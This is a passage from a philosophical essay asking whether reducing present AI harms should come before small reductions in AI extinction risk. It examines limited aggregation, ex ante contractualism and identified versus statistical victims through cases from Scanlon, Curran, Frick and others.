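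The view is much harder to accept when the numbers are large. It implies that 10,000 fatal car accidents are no worse than one accident that kills somebody else. Moreno admits that this is a serious problem and offers a partial answer. People who don't yet know which group they will be in could all agree to a policy of saving the larger group, since it gives each of them a better chance. This answer would support Programme B, because someone who had no idea whether they would be among A's 1,000 beneficiaries would prefer B by the same 28 to 1. But Moreno requires the ignorance to be real, and people whose benefits have already stopped know which group they are in.

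T. M. Scanlon's view is more moderate and more influential. In his best-known example, retold in Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a technician called Jones is getting very painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. You can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes, which would annoy many millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks you must free him, however many people are watching.

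His explanation is contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if others could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People may reject a principle only for reasons of their own, so the viewers can't add their annoyances together into one large objection. We have to compare Jones's claim with each viewer's separately, and Jones's is stronger every time.

Scanlon lets numbers break ties. If you can save either one person or two others from death, you should save the two, because otherwise the second of them could complain that you acted just as you would have if he hadn't been there. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists, extends the argument to unequal harms. Suppose you can either save Nora's life or prevent some number of other people from becoming paraplegic. If only one person would become paraplegic, you should save Nora. Each further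 person has a complaint if their presence makes no difference to what you do, and at some number you should prevent the paraplegia instead. But no number of paper cuts should count against Nora's life.

### Which claims are large enough to count

Limited aggregation is meant to capture that last pair of judgements, that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of paper cuts can. Its defenders say that a claim is relevant if it is large enough compared with the strongest claim against it. They add up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and ignore the rest.

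Alex Voorhoeve gives the most developed account of relevance. He starts from the idea that we may each care more about our own lives than about a stranger's, within limits. You needn't give up the use of your legs to save a stranger's life, but you must put up with a headache to save it. When help is scarce, helping one person may mean not helping another. If you would have had to give up a benefit yourself to spare the other person, you can't justifiably demand it from a third party at that person's expense.

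This makes the threshold less arbitrary than a bare number would be, but not precise. Suppose a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. A claim of 1 unit would then count against A's claims of 10 units. B's claims are about 1/286,000 as strong as A's, so they would fail this test and most others anyone might propose.

### Curran's donor

A headache is a small loss, whereas each person's claim to Programme B is a tiny chance of avoiding a very large loss. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) argues that both kinds of claim should be treated the same way. She is arguing against the longtermist case for prioritising people in the very far future, but her central example could be about people alive today.

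A philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Or he can fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe killing everyone in a country of 100 million people. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives and the treatment saves ten.

Curran considers four ways to resist the conclusion that Arthur should fund the research. One can reject aggregation completely or only in part, and in either case judge claims ex ante or ex post.

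If we take the ex ante view and reject aggregation completely, Arthur must treat the patients. Each patient faces near-certain death without the money, while the research has a one in two million chance of saving any given citizen. A patient therefore has the stronger claim in every pairwise comparison with a citizen.

Limited aggregation could change this only if a tiny risk of death were relevant to near-certain death. Curran tests this with Voorhoeve's idea that a smaller claim is relevant only if the person who has it may put it ahead of someone else's larger claim. Harry sees a child choking across a road, with nobody else around. Visibility is poor, and there is a very small chance that a car will appear and kill him as he crosses. Harry must cross anyway. If he may not protect himself from that risk at the cost of the child's life, then Arthur may not count such risks against the patients'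 lives. Curran acknowledges that some people react differently to more artificial cases, such as entering a lottery with a small chance of death to save someone, but she trusts everyday cases more. Harry's case seems convincing, at least for risks as small as one in two million.

The ex post view also favours the patients, because an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one. If each citizen's risk were independent of everyone else's, about 100 citizens would die if Arthur treated the patients and about 50 if he funded the research. Curran agrees that he would then be weighing fifty deaths against ten. But in the AI case no possible outcome has 50 deaths. Instead of 50 claims at nearly full strength, there are 100 million claims, each of which Curran discounts to reflect the one in two million chance that the research makes the difference. Each of these claims is weaker than a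 patient's when the two are compared as a pair.

Curran argues that the heavily discounted claims are also irrelevant on the remaining view, ex post limited aggregation. Arthur can't tell the ten that he is letting them die to save fifty others, since he is almost sure that nobody else would have died. Someone also may not refuse to save a life merely because doing so raises their own risk of death by one in two million.

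This is the most contestable of the four results. Arthur can truthfully tell the ten that his choice might save 100 million people, though it probably won't. It isn't obvious that this shows them less respect than saying that he expects to save fifty. Curran answers that mathematical expectations have no moral importance of their own and matter only so far as they track what we can reasonably expect to happen. People who think that a real chance of 100 million deaths is a weighty reason, even when the deaths will almost certainly not happen, will reject that premise, which is almost all that they and Curran disagree about.

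Curran answers two other objections. The first is that her example uses a very small initial risk, whereas many people think the real risk is large. She replies that the strength of a claim depends on how much the intervention changes the risk, whatever the risk was to begin with. An estimate like Hubinger's, of more than 10% within ten years, therefore doesn't in itself strengthen anybody's claim to Programme B. (She allows one qualification, which is that people who face a large risk may be badly off in expectation and so deserve some priority.)

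The second objection concerns the order of the steps. Suppose we first decide which harms, at full size, are relevant to which, and only then discount for probability. Death is certainly relevant to death, so Arthur could add up 100 million deaths, discount the total, and arrive at fifty against ten. Curran replies with the example of a remote island with one inhabitant. A new flight path over it would save many passengers a lot of time but create a tiny risk that a plane falls on the islander. If we discount last, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to a death, however improbable, so the rule would forbid the flight path, along with almost all ordinary activities.

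The reply defeats this rule, but there may be better ones. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' analysis, who was writing a paper on limited aggregation, said that its more plausible versions allow work on extinction risk. The commenter did not say how those versions would apply to Arthur's choice.

### Why ex post reasoning helps a vaccine more than Programme B

Programme B looked stronger ex post in the first section because the losses it might prevent are larger than any that A prevents. Curran's discounting removes this advantage, because a claim of 35 with a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference is worth 0.000035, the same as ex ante.

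An ordinary safety measure does much better than Programme B. For example, a vaccine might give each of the 8 billion people alive an independent one-in-a-million chance of avoiding an early death that would deprive them of 35 units. As under Programme B, each person's expected gain is 0.000035 units and the total is 280,000. But the vaccine will almost certainly save about 8,000 people, whereas Programme B has a 999,999 in a million chance of saving nobody. Ex post, the people the vaccine saves have claims of 35 units at almost full strength, so it beats Programme A even when claims are compared one pair at a time.

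Moreno illustrates the same difference on a smaller scale with a ship carrying 1,000 people. You can cut the ship's probability of sinking by 0.001, or give 1,000 patients a drug that cuts each one's probability of dying by 0.001. Either way you save one person in expectation, but the chance of saving anyone is 0.001 for the ship and more than 0.6 for the drug. Moreno thinks even someone who refuses to add up claims should care about that chance, because it is the chance of satisfying at least one strong claim.

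Moreno first argues that refusing to aggregate seems to favour the far future, because the worst-off person who will ever live and the person we could benefit most are probably both among the many people still to come. But we have so little chance of reaching either of them that the argument ends up favouring people closer to the present. Extinction and misaligned AI resemble the ship, because they would affect everyone together. Moreno tentatively concludes that people who reject aggregation should focus on the near to medium term, and should support work to prevent extinction only if it has a good enough chance of succeeding.

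Rejecting aggregation also removes the huge advantage that Programme B gained from future people at the end of the previous section. If 8 billion tiny claims can't outweigh one large claim, adding another 100 trillion makes no difference. This holds even if future people have the same kind of claims as the living, which Curran grants for the sake of argument. Rejecting aggregation is therefore a stronger ground for ranking present harms first than priority to the worse off, which left Programme B far ahead once future lives counted.

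### A larger cut in the risk

All of this assumes that the cut in risk is tiny. The table shows how B's claims change as the cut grows. In the third column, one unit counts as a year of good life.

| Cut in extinction risk | Each person's claim to B | In time | Compared with a claim to A | B's total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000035 units | 18 minutes | 1/286,000 | 280,000 units |
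| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0035 units | 31 hours | 1/2,900 | 28 million units |
| 1 in 100 | 0.35 units | 4 months | 1/29 | 2.8 billion units |
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 units | 3.5 years | about 1/3 | 28 billion units |

Someone who rejects aggregation completely should choose A in every row, because an individual's claim under B is stronger than one under A only when the cut in risk exceeds two in seven, or about 29 percentage points. The choice would be the same if A had one beneficiary instead of 1,000. A government that compared claims one pair at a time would therefore have to spare a single person a loss of ten years rather than cut the chance that everybody dies by 25 percentage points, which would save 2 billion people in expectation. That conclusion is hard to believe, which is a strong reason to prefer limited aggregation.

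On the limited view, a cut of one percentage point probably changes the verdict. Most people would say that you may refuse to run a 1% risk of dying 35 years early, even if running it would spare a stranger a certain loss of ten years. If so, the test that Curran takes from Voorhoeve no longer excludes B's claims, which far outweigh A's, at 2.8 billion units to 10,000. Programme A would need 280 million beneficiaries to match that. A stricter threshold, such as one tenth, would still exclude B's claims and leave A ahead.

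A one-in-10,000 cut in risk is harder to judge. You should probably run a risk of that size for the stranger, in which case B's claims don't count, but this is less clear than it was for Harry. Near the threshold, a small change in the facts can therefore take 8 billion claims from counting for nothing to outweighing the opposing claims by thousands to one or more.

Rethink Priorities accepts this sensitivity. Its analysis compares work on extinction with the Against Malaria Foundation, the AMF of the title, which pays for bednets. The argument has three steps:

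- We should prevent a few grave harms that are otherwise certain rather than any number of comparatively tiny ones.
- The same goes for probabilities of harm. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each, and you can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs, you should help Amy, even though helping the others would save two lives in expectation and helping her saves half a life.
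- Bednets cut some people's risk of death by much more than work on extinction cuts anyone's.

The third step is a factual claim. Rethink Priorities concedes that even a contractualist would favor work on AI over bednets if the risk to people now alive were high enough and the work reduced it enough. It doubts that most people's estimates are that high, and mentions one in 10,000 as a common assumption for how much such work might reduce the risk.

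A donor who can afford a few thousand bednets can't plausibly cut extinction risk by a percentage point, but a legislature deciding whether to license the most powerful AI systems might reasonably think it could. The case against aggregation is therefore a better guide for the donor than for the legislature, though much of the public argument about which AI risk should come first is about laws.

### Ordinary public safety

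Critics say that views of this kind would forbid uncontroversial spending. Curran takes this objection seriously in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. In one example, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in the city below. An expensive engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation. The same money could instead cure Donald, who lives far away and will otherwise die. Governments should surely deal with the volcano. But comparing claims one pair at a time favours Donald ex ante, because each resident faces only a 0.05% risk, and also ex post, because the residents would live or die together, so the chance that any of them dies is just as small.

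Curran offers two solutions. One is to judge whole programmes of safety spending instead of single projects. A single project will most likely save nobody, but a government that protects its people against many floods and eruptions can be nearly certain that it will save lives somewhere. The people it saves then have claims at close to full strength.

She points out two weaknesses in the defence. First, it works only for a programme that is nearly certain to save someone. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but comparing claims one pair at a time still rules it out, because a claim discounted by 30% is weaker than an undiscounted one. (Limited aggregation can handle that case, since the discounted claims are strong enough to count.) Second, the defence can let in useless projects, because a good programme is still justified as a whole after one is added.

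Her other solution depends on why the chance of saving anyone is low. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, and we are unsure only about when one will come. Over a long enough period, they will almost certainly be useful. With catastrophes in the far future, she argues, we don't know whether our efforts would make any difference, and waiting longer doesn't remove that uncertainty.

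It isn't clear that either defence excludes claims to work on AI risk. Curran thinks that bundling projects on catastrophic risk won't make the claims to them strong enough, since each project achieves so little that the bundle would have to be impossibly large. She thinks they achieve so little because we can't control the very far future, but the people most worried about AI expect the danger within ten years. If all the work on controlling AI together cut the risk by ten percentage points, each living person's claim to the whole programme would be 3.5 units, about a third as strong as a claim to A. Anyone who accepts limited aggregation should then count these claims. Whether the work could achieve that much is a factual question, and the methods for controlling advanced AI are far less proven than earthquake-resistant buildings.

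Flood protection would still differ from reducing extinction risk. Floods recur, so a flood programme eventually saves somebody, whereas extinction can happen only once, and even a ten-percentage-point cut in its risk has a 90% chance of making no difference. People who want to spend on volcanoes and not on AI can appeal to this difference only if they treat near-certainty of saving someone as important in itself, which would also rule out spending on a country's only volcano.

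### Choices that go round in a circle

Limited aggregation also has trouble with consistency. Suppose the threshold is one tenth and Programme B cuts extinction risk by one percentage point, so that each claim to it is 0.35. Suppose also that a third option, Programme C, gives 10,000 people 2 units each.

- Between A and C, C's claims are a fifth as strong as A's and therefore count. C wins by 20,000 units to 10,000.
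- Between C and B, B's claims are more than a sixth as strong as C's and also count. B wins by 2.8 billion units to 20,000.
- Between B and A, B's claims are only 1/29 as strong as A's and don't count. A wins.

The fund prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, so whichever it chooses, it prefers another. The cycle remains even if the cut in risk is smaller. Five intermediate programmes are enough to connect A to the original Programme B, which cuts the risk by one in a million.

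Defenders can respond by comparing every claim with the strongest claim that any available option would satisfy. When all three programmes are available, A then makes B's claims irrelevant, and the fund should choose C. But if A becomes unavailable, the fund should switch from C to B, although neither has changed. This is odd, though perhaps less odd than a circular ranking, and some philosophers may accept it in order to hold that we should save Jones.

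A related objection concerns the threshold below which a small claim is irrelevant to a large one. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' analysis argues that the pleasure of an ice cream is surely relevant to the loss of one second of somebody's life. If it is relevant to the loss of some number of seconds, it is hard to see how adding one more could make it irrelevant. Repeating this step makes the ice cream relevant to the loss of a whole life. The commenter suggests that the chain might break where losing more time would prevent a person from achieving some all-or-nothing goal, such as getting married. That may explain a few breaks, but similar chains can be built from harms that have no such stopping point.

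Comparing claims one pair at a time avoids thresholds but has its own difficulties. Another comment describes a donor who is sure to help one person, A, and wonders whether to investigate B and C as well. If investigating both would give each person a one in three chance of help, A would lose 67 percentage points while B and C would gain only 33 each, so the donor shouldn't investigate. If the donor considers B first, A loses 50 points and B gains 50, which is acceptable. Adding C afterwards costs A and B 17 points each and gives C 33, so it is required. Whether the donor may give all three an equal chance therefore depends on whether B and C are considered together or one after the other.

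Adding up everyone's claims avoids all these problems, but it means leaving Jones to his shocks if enough people are watching. It would be rash to dismiss either view for having awkward results. Curran ends by wondering whether any moral theory can consistently protect the one person in cases like his and still allow us to attend to catastrophic risks.

### Present harms that are small and widely spread

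Not all present AI harms are like those Programme A would prevent. Many systems do a little harm to a great many people, whose claims would not count on a view that sets small claims aside. Suppose each of 100 million people loses a hundredth of a unit in a data leak. The total loss is a million units, a hundred times what Programme A would prevent, but on this view each person's claim is far too small to count against the claims of those Programme A would help.

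Biased hiring software is an intermediate case. Suppose it lowers a million applicants' chances of a job by one percentage point each, and the job is worth 5 units over a lifetime. Ex ante, each applicant has a claim of 0.05, 1/200 the strength of a claim to A. Ex post, about 10,000 people miss out on jobs they would have had, and each has a claim of 5. Those claims are relevant to claims to A on almost any threshold, and together they outweigh the claims to A by 50,000 units to 10,000. Limited aggregation applied ex ante would ignore the applicants whenever a claim as strong as a claim to A was on the other side, so anyone who cares about hiring bias has a reason to judge claims ex post.

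Nor does the view keep money on AI once it has moved it away from extinction. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' analysis imagines a disease that will kill one woman, Mary, unless the United States spends a billion dollars on a cure. That is about three dollars for each American, and nobody's claim to three dollars compares with Mary's claim to her life. The commenter thinks this refutes contractualism as a guide to spending limited resources. At the very least, Mary's claim is stronger than that of someone who loses welfare payments for a time, so the fund would have to pay for her treatment before it repaired any software. (Whether it matters that we know who Mary is, is a separate issue.)

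The all-or-none point also applies to some of the social harms that Narayanan and Kapoor rank above catastrophe, such as democratic backsliding. A project that slightly lowers the chance that a country loses its democracy will probably make no difference to anyone, but if it does, it will affect the whole population together. Its beneficiaries have the same kind of claim as the people whom Programme B might save, and the loss each would avoid is usually smaller than an early death.

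## Known victims and statistical victims

Mary's case is compelling partly because we know who she is. The billion dollars for her cure might well save more people if it were spent on safer roads, but nobody could say which people, and few voters would demand safer roads instead of Mary's cure.

The American economist Thomas Schelling described this tendency in a 1968 essay. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes its best-known passage, in which a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas and strangers flood the post office with small donations. When the same public learns that Massachusetts hospitals will get worse without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone offers money. Towns behave similarly when they spend millions to rescue someone trapped in a mine but won't pay $200,000 for a guardrail that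 would save a life a year on average. According to a discussion on Econlib, Schelling did not think this irrational, because people see running a small risk on the road as different from abandoning a known victim in distress.

The girl and the hospital patients differ in at least three ways. We know who she is, she bears the whole danger herself whereas each patient faces a small risk, and she is ill now while the extra deaths would come later.

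These features often occur together, but they needn't. A ship's passenger list names everyone aboard, though each passenger has only a small chance of drowning. If a murderer on the ship has secretly picked a victim, one person bears all the danger, but we don't know who. Someone who has just swallowed a poison that takes thirty years to work is a known victim and certain to be harmed, but not soon. An argument for helping known victims first may justify giving weight to only one of the three features, and the victims of present AI harm don't always have all three.

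### Experiments on giving

In *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tried to isolate the effect of the victim having already been determined. In a laboratory game, people gave more to compensate players who lost money when the losers had already been picked at random than when they were about to be. In a field study, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit. The givers in both studies learned nothing about who the recipients were.

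In a later and better-known set of experiments, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then asked them to donate to fight hunger in Africa. In one experiment, people who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who saw both gave $1.43. They also found that teaching people about the discrepancy made them give less to the girl and no more to the statistical victims.

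These results have not held up well. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two of the 2007 experiments on a much larger scale and found no effect. Their best estimate of the share of variation explained was zero, and the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.3%. Some doubt remains because their participants made hypothetical donations, whereas the original ones gave away real money. But it is no longer safe to assume that people in general strongly prefer to help known victims.

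Even a large effect would have settled little about right and wrong. A judgement caused by sympathy isn't necessarily mistaken, since sympathy is also why many people help strangers at all, but it isn't necessarily correct either. Giving twice as much after reading about one child as after reading about millions is hard to defend, but the mistake could be giving too little to the millions.

The weakness of the evidence is inconvenient for both sides of the AI dispute. People who put extinction first can't easily dismiss their opponents as victims of a well-established bias. Those who put present harm first need to argue that known victims have a special claim, because they can't rely on everyone sharing that intuition.

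### Frick's argument for the known victim

The philosopher Johann Frick has given the most careful one. He accepts Scanlon's contractualism but measures each person's claim ex ante. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
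- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and an independent 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already name from their genes.

Vaccines 2 and 3 should each lead to about 1,000 deaths, but Frick ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 then gives each child an expected 9.99, against 8 from Vaccine 1. A doctor treating only one child would choose Vaccine 2 for that child's sake, and the same reasoning holds for each of the million. Afterwards the doctor can tell even the parents of a child who died that the choice was in their child's best interest. Nobody could honestly say this about Vaccine 3 to the parents of the 1,000 children whose deaths were certain from the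 start.

Frick argues for helping known victims using a case in which people's interests conflict. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 future workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, and the rescue would save one. Frick first compares Jones with a single worker, Bob. Certain death is worse than an extra two percentage points of risk, so Jones has the stronger claim. The other 99 workers each have the same claim as Bob, and contractualism does not allow these claims to be added together. Frick concludes that we should rescue Jones.

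Health policy raises the same problem on a large scale. In 2009 Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that a limited budget for HIV/AIDS in Africa should go to prevention if that saved more lives than treating people already ill, because every life has equal worth. People who are already ill are in Jones's position, and those whom prevention might protect are in Bob's. Frick (2015), in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, disputes Brock and Wikler's claim that equal worth rules out any priority for identified lives. Macklin and Cowan (2012), in *Given Resource Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, had taken a similar position when new prevention methods began to require the same drugs that patients needed.

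Frick's argument starts from a contrast between certainty and risk that the legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks is rare in practice. Even someone who fires a gun at another person's head isn't certain to hurt them, because the gun may misfire or be empty. Likewise, the rescuers may fail to reach Jones, or he may dig himself out. We face larger and smaller risks instead, and Fried argues that no policy can manage risk without trading some people's losses against other people's gains, which is what contractualists hoped to avoid. Her point means that the gap between Jones and Bob is one of degree, though it is still large, since 98% is far more than two percentage points. It also means that a ban on adding up claims has to work for almost everything a government does.

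### Rescues that cost lives

Suppose the owners of 50 mines face the same choice and each rescues the trapped miner. Each owner can defend the decision with Frick's argument. Together they save 50 people but forgo safety work that would have saved about 100.

Suppose a mine has 101 workers, one of whom will be trapped at random. Each worker's risk of death is about 3% under a rule of always rescuing, and about 2% under a rule of spending the money on safety instead. Before the accident, the safety rule is therefore better for everyone, and the miners themselves would have chosen it. Once Jones is trapped, however, the ex ante view implies that the rule should be broken to rescue him.

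Frick replies to this kind of objection with the Decomposition Test, which requires each separate act to be justifiable to each person at the time of acting (Steuwer 2021, *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*). A lottery that picks a few people for dreadful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but that wouldn't justify what the doctors then did to the losers. The reply is convincing about experiments, where somebody does the harm, but less so about mines, where leaving Jones means failing to help one person in order to help others. In that case, keeping to a rule that everybody had reason to want seems defensible.

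Frick also accepts that his view gives the wrong answer when the number of other workers is large enough. If 1,000 of them would benefit instead of 100, rescuing Jones would lead to about 20 expected deaths, and he thinks that at some such number we should let Jones die. This requires adding to contractualism a principle that counts the total loss of life. Rüger objects that any theory can avoid its bad results by borrowing a principle from another theory when needed.

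This concession weakens the case for Programme A. Programme B saves 8,000 living people in expectation. If 20 expected deaths can outweigh Jones's life, it isn't obvious why 8,000 can't outweigh a loss of 10 units each for 1,000 people. Frick could answer that some of the 1,000 workers would almost certainly die, whereas B will almost certainly save nobody. But then the objection to B is that it will probably make no difference, and that objection doesn't depend on knowing who the victims are.

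### When only ignorance differs

The ex ante view also treats identical dangers differently depending on what the rescuers know. Rüger imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must choose whether he fires at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Thicker glass will deflect the bullets fired at those 25, but each hostage will be left slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. You can see that Zeta is in the last box. Contractualists will say that saving her life comes before preventing 25 minor injuries.

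Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, so neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage then has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the last box. Each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at that box and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the other 25. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the last box. Rüger can't see why someone should die because the boxes are opaque. Taking numbers into account doesn't help Frick here, because a utilitarian would also choose the last box.

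The miner case shows the same thing. Suppose rescuers hear one man knocking but have lost the shift list, so he could be any of 100 men who haven't yet phoned home. Rescuing him raises each man's chance of survival by one percentage point, while the safety work raises each future worker's by two. On the ex ante view, the future workers now have the stronger claims and the rescuers should leave the man to die, though they would have saved him if they had found the list.

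Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, accepts that ignorance can matter in this way. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), he argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everyone, because it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and dealing with a group may just be a matter of dealing with many individuals this way. Anyone who would protect the person in the opaque box therefore has to explain how acts that are fine individually become wrong together. According to a review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hare calls the choice between this view and its main rival a difficult, open problem.

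Hare's challenge threatens Programme A. If nobody had any idea who A's 1,000 beneficiaries were, each of 8 billion people would have an expected gain of about 0.00000125 units from A and 0.000035 from B. B would then give everyone better prospects, so Hare's principle and Frick's would both favour it, even though who suffers and how much would be unchanged.

Judging outcomes instead of prospects would make less depend on ignorance, but it has its own difficulty. Joe Horton's *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017) presents this as a dilemma. Minimizing the strongest individual complaint gives implausible results in cases of risk, whether we measure complaints ex ante or ex post. The glass boxes illustrate the trouble with ex ante complaints, and an example from Steuwer illustrates the trouble with ex post ones. A pollutant will cost every Californian a little finger unless the authorities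 release a chemical that carries a 1 in 40 million risk of death for each person. Among 40 million residents, somebody will probably die, so an ex post contractualist may have to forbid the release. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of any death is about 1%, and the release looks acceptable. Every county could therefore permissibly release the chemical even if the state could not, although each resident faces the same risk either way.

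Those who accept aggregation can say that the whole project was a mistake. Some who accept it only in part draw a narrower conclusion. Tomi Francis, for example, agrees that trivial harms can't outweigh a serious one, but objects that the ex ante view gives identified victims implausibly high priority. In a choice close to the one between A and B, Francis argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people, even if this means letting a few people suffer the same harm for certain.

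### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer offers a way to protect the person in the opaque box without judging by outcomes. He distinguishes risks that exist only because we lack information from risks that are real chances in the world. In one of his cases, taken from Michael Otsuka, a dust cloud will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians, someone with a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who it is, but that person is already doomed to die if the cloud comes, so Steuwer gives them a claim at full strength. If a truly random wheel in the sky picked the victim instead, somebody would be luckless but no one would be doomed beforehand, so each Californian's claim would be tiny.

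Steuwer supports the distinction with a story about a wartime air base in the Pacific, though the writer who told it could not vouch for it. Only one in four crews survived their full set of missions. Under another plan, half the planes would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed safe. The plan would have doubled the average chance of survival, but the base refused it. Steuwer thinks the refusal was right because the plan would have doomed half the pilots. Nir Eyal suggests that the plan seems wrong because the commanders, not the enemy, would have been killing their own men. Steuwer replies that he would feel the same if saboteurs had emptied the tanks and the commanders could still call the planes back.

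This view suits those who put present harms first better than Frick's does. When a welfare system applies fixed rules to fixed records, the rules and records already determine who will be cut off, even if nobody has checked. The victims are doomed in Steuwer's sense, so they have full claims before anyone can name them. But the distinction between doomed and luckless victims leads to strange results. If the software broke ties with a truly random number, some victims would be merely luckless and have weaker claims, though they would lose the same money for equally little reason.

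### Concentrated risk and fair chances

Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health, focused on how risk is spread. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (Daniels 2012) allows a very minimal form of identification, in which we needn't know the victim's name. Żuradzki explains Daniels's argument with a case in which Alice and one of four other women will die unless you help. You can save either Alice or whichever of the four would otherwise die, so one person dies either way. Without help, Alice is certain to die, while each of the other four has a 25% chance of dying. Daniels thinks this difference is a reason to save Alice, and that the reason gets stronger as the other group's risk is spread more widely. He also came to think that reasonable people can disagree about whether the difference has moral force.

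Żuradzki shows that a concern for spreading chances fairly can favour the unknown victim. Suppose five men will die unless you act. You can save one of them, Anthony, for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing which. Saving Anthony leaves the others with no chance, while the alternative gives each of them a 25% chance. If chances are goods to be shared fairly, the second option looks fairer, and Anthony loses out because he is the only one whose fate you could know.

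A deeper objection is that a chance of survival may have no value apart from survival. Hare points out that someone who dies is no better off for having had good odds. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, similarly denies that a distribution of risks can be fair or unfair in itself.

If chances do matter, an increase in someone's chance of survival probably matters less the higher that chance already is. Stefánsson uses this idea in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* to justify saving identified people at the expense of a somewhat greater number of statistical ones. If, for example, the value of a chance of survival is its square root, raising Jones's chance from 0% to 100% is worth 1, and raising 100 workers' chances from 97% to 99% is worth 1.01 in total. The safety work's two-to-one advantage in expected lives saved then almost disappears.

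Extending this idea much further gives absurd results. To make up the factor of 28 that Programme A needs, we could replace the square root with the 28th root. But then giving a doomed person a one-in-a-million chance of rescue would be worth about 61% as much as rescuing them outright. Hare's own defence of known victims is weaker still. He has argued for concentrating benefits on one person, which favours Alice, but he holds that we should help two statistical people rather than one identified person. So a concern with how chances are spread can break ties and perhaps outweigh a modest difference in numbers, which is far less than the ranking requires.

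### Arrests, hiring software and extinction

Present AI harms vary in all three features that Schelling's example combines, and extinction has an unusual mixture of them.

| | Do we know who the victims are? | Is each victim's risk high? | Is the harm happening now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in jail after a false face match | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Applicants whom biased hiring software rejects | Mostly no | Only for those who would have got the job | Yes |
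| Everyone alive, if AI causes extinction | Yes | Only on a high estimate of the risk | No |

The arrested man is a typical known victim. Most people harmed by biased hiring software are not, because a rejected applicant rarely learns the reason and often would not have got the job anyway. If we gave special weight only to people we can identify, most victims of biased hiring would get none.

Frick's ex ante view lets a decision-maker treat victims as unknown if identifying them would be very expensive, but not if it would be simple and cheap. A particularly bad consequence is that a company could weaken the claims of the people it rejects by never checking its hiring software and keeping no records that would make checking cheap. Żuradzki points out more generally that, on the ex ante view, whether a decision is right may depend on how willing the decision-maker is to find out who the victims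 are.

The view can also count against the man in jail. If face recognition makes each resident of a large city slightly safer in return for a tiny risk of wrongful arrest, everybody gains ex ante, so nobody has a complaint when the police start using it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. Anyone moved by this man's arrest will want to say that the system's benefits to others don't cancel his complaint, and that requires looking at what happened to him rather than at his prospects beforehand.

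We know that biased hiring has victims but not who they are, whereas extinction would harm everyone but may never happen. A census could in principle list the beneficiaries of Programme B by name. So if being identifiable by name gave a person's claim more weight, B would get that extra weight 8 billion times over, and more reliably than a programme to repair hiring software. Steuwer's distinction doesn't help B in the same way, because it gives full claims to people who are certain to be harmed but whom we can't identify.

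The difference between A and B is the size of each person's risk. Suppose the faulty welfare software hasn't started running and will wrongly cut off 1,000 of a million claimants, but nobody knows which ones. Each claimant's expected loss is then 0.01 units. That is a thousandth of a known victim's loss, but about 286 times anyone's expected gain from B. Not knowing who the victims are would reverse the comparison only if the 1,000 were among more than about 286 million people. So when a harm falls on a limited group, such as welfare claimants in one country, whether we can name the victims makes little difference.

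It matters that a harm is happening now mainly because help may soon come too late. Jones, for example, can't wait for next year's budget. But a future danger can have a deadline too, and someone who expects uncontrollable AI within ten years will think there is little time to prevent it. We can also check whether a remedy for a present harm works, which is a reason to trust the figures for Programme A more than those for Programme B, but expected value calculations already account for this difference in reliability.

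Of the three features, only concentrated risk gives much support to ranking present harm first, and that support comes mainly from comparing single claims, as Curran also does. Someone who has already refused to add up tiny claims therefore can't count the pull of known victims as a separate reason of similar weight. The support, like that comparison, weakens as the achievable reduction in extinction risk grows.

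## Whether people who may never exist have claims

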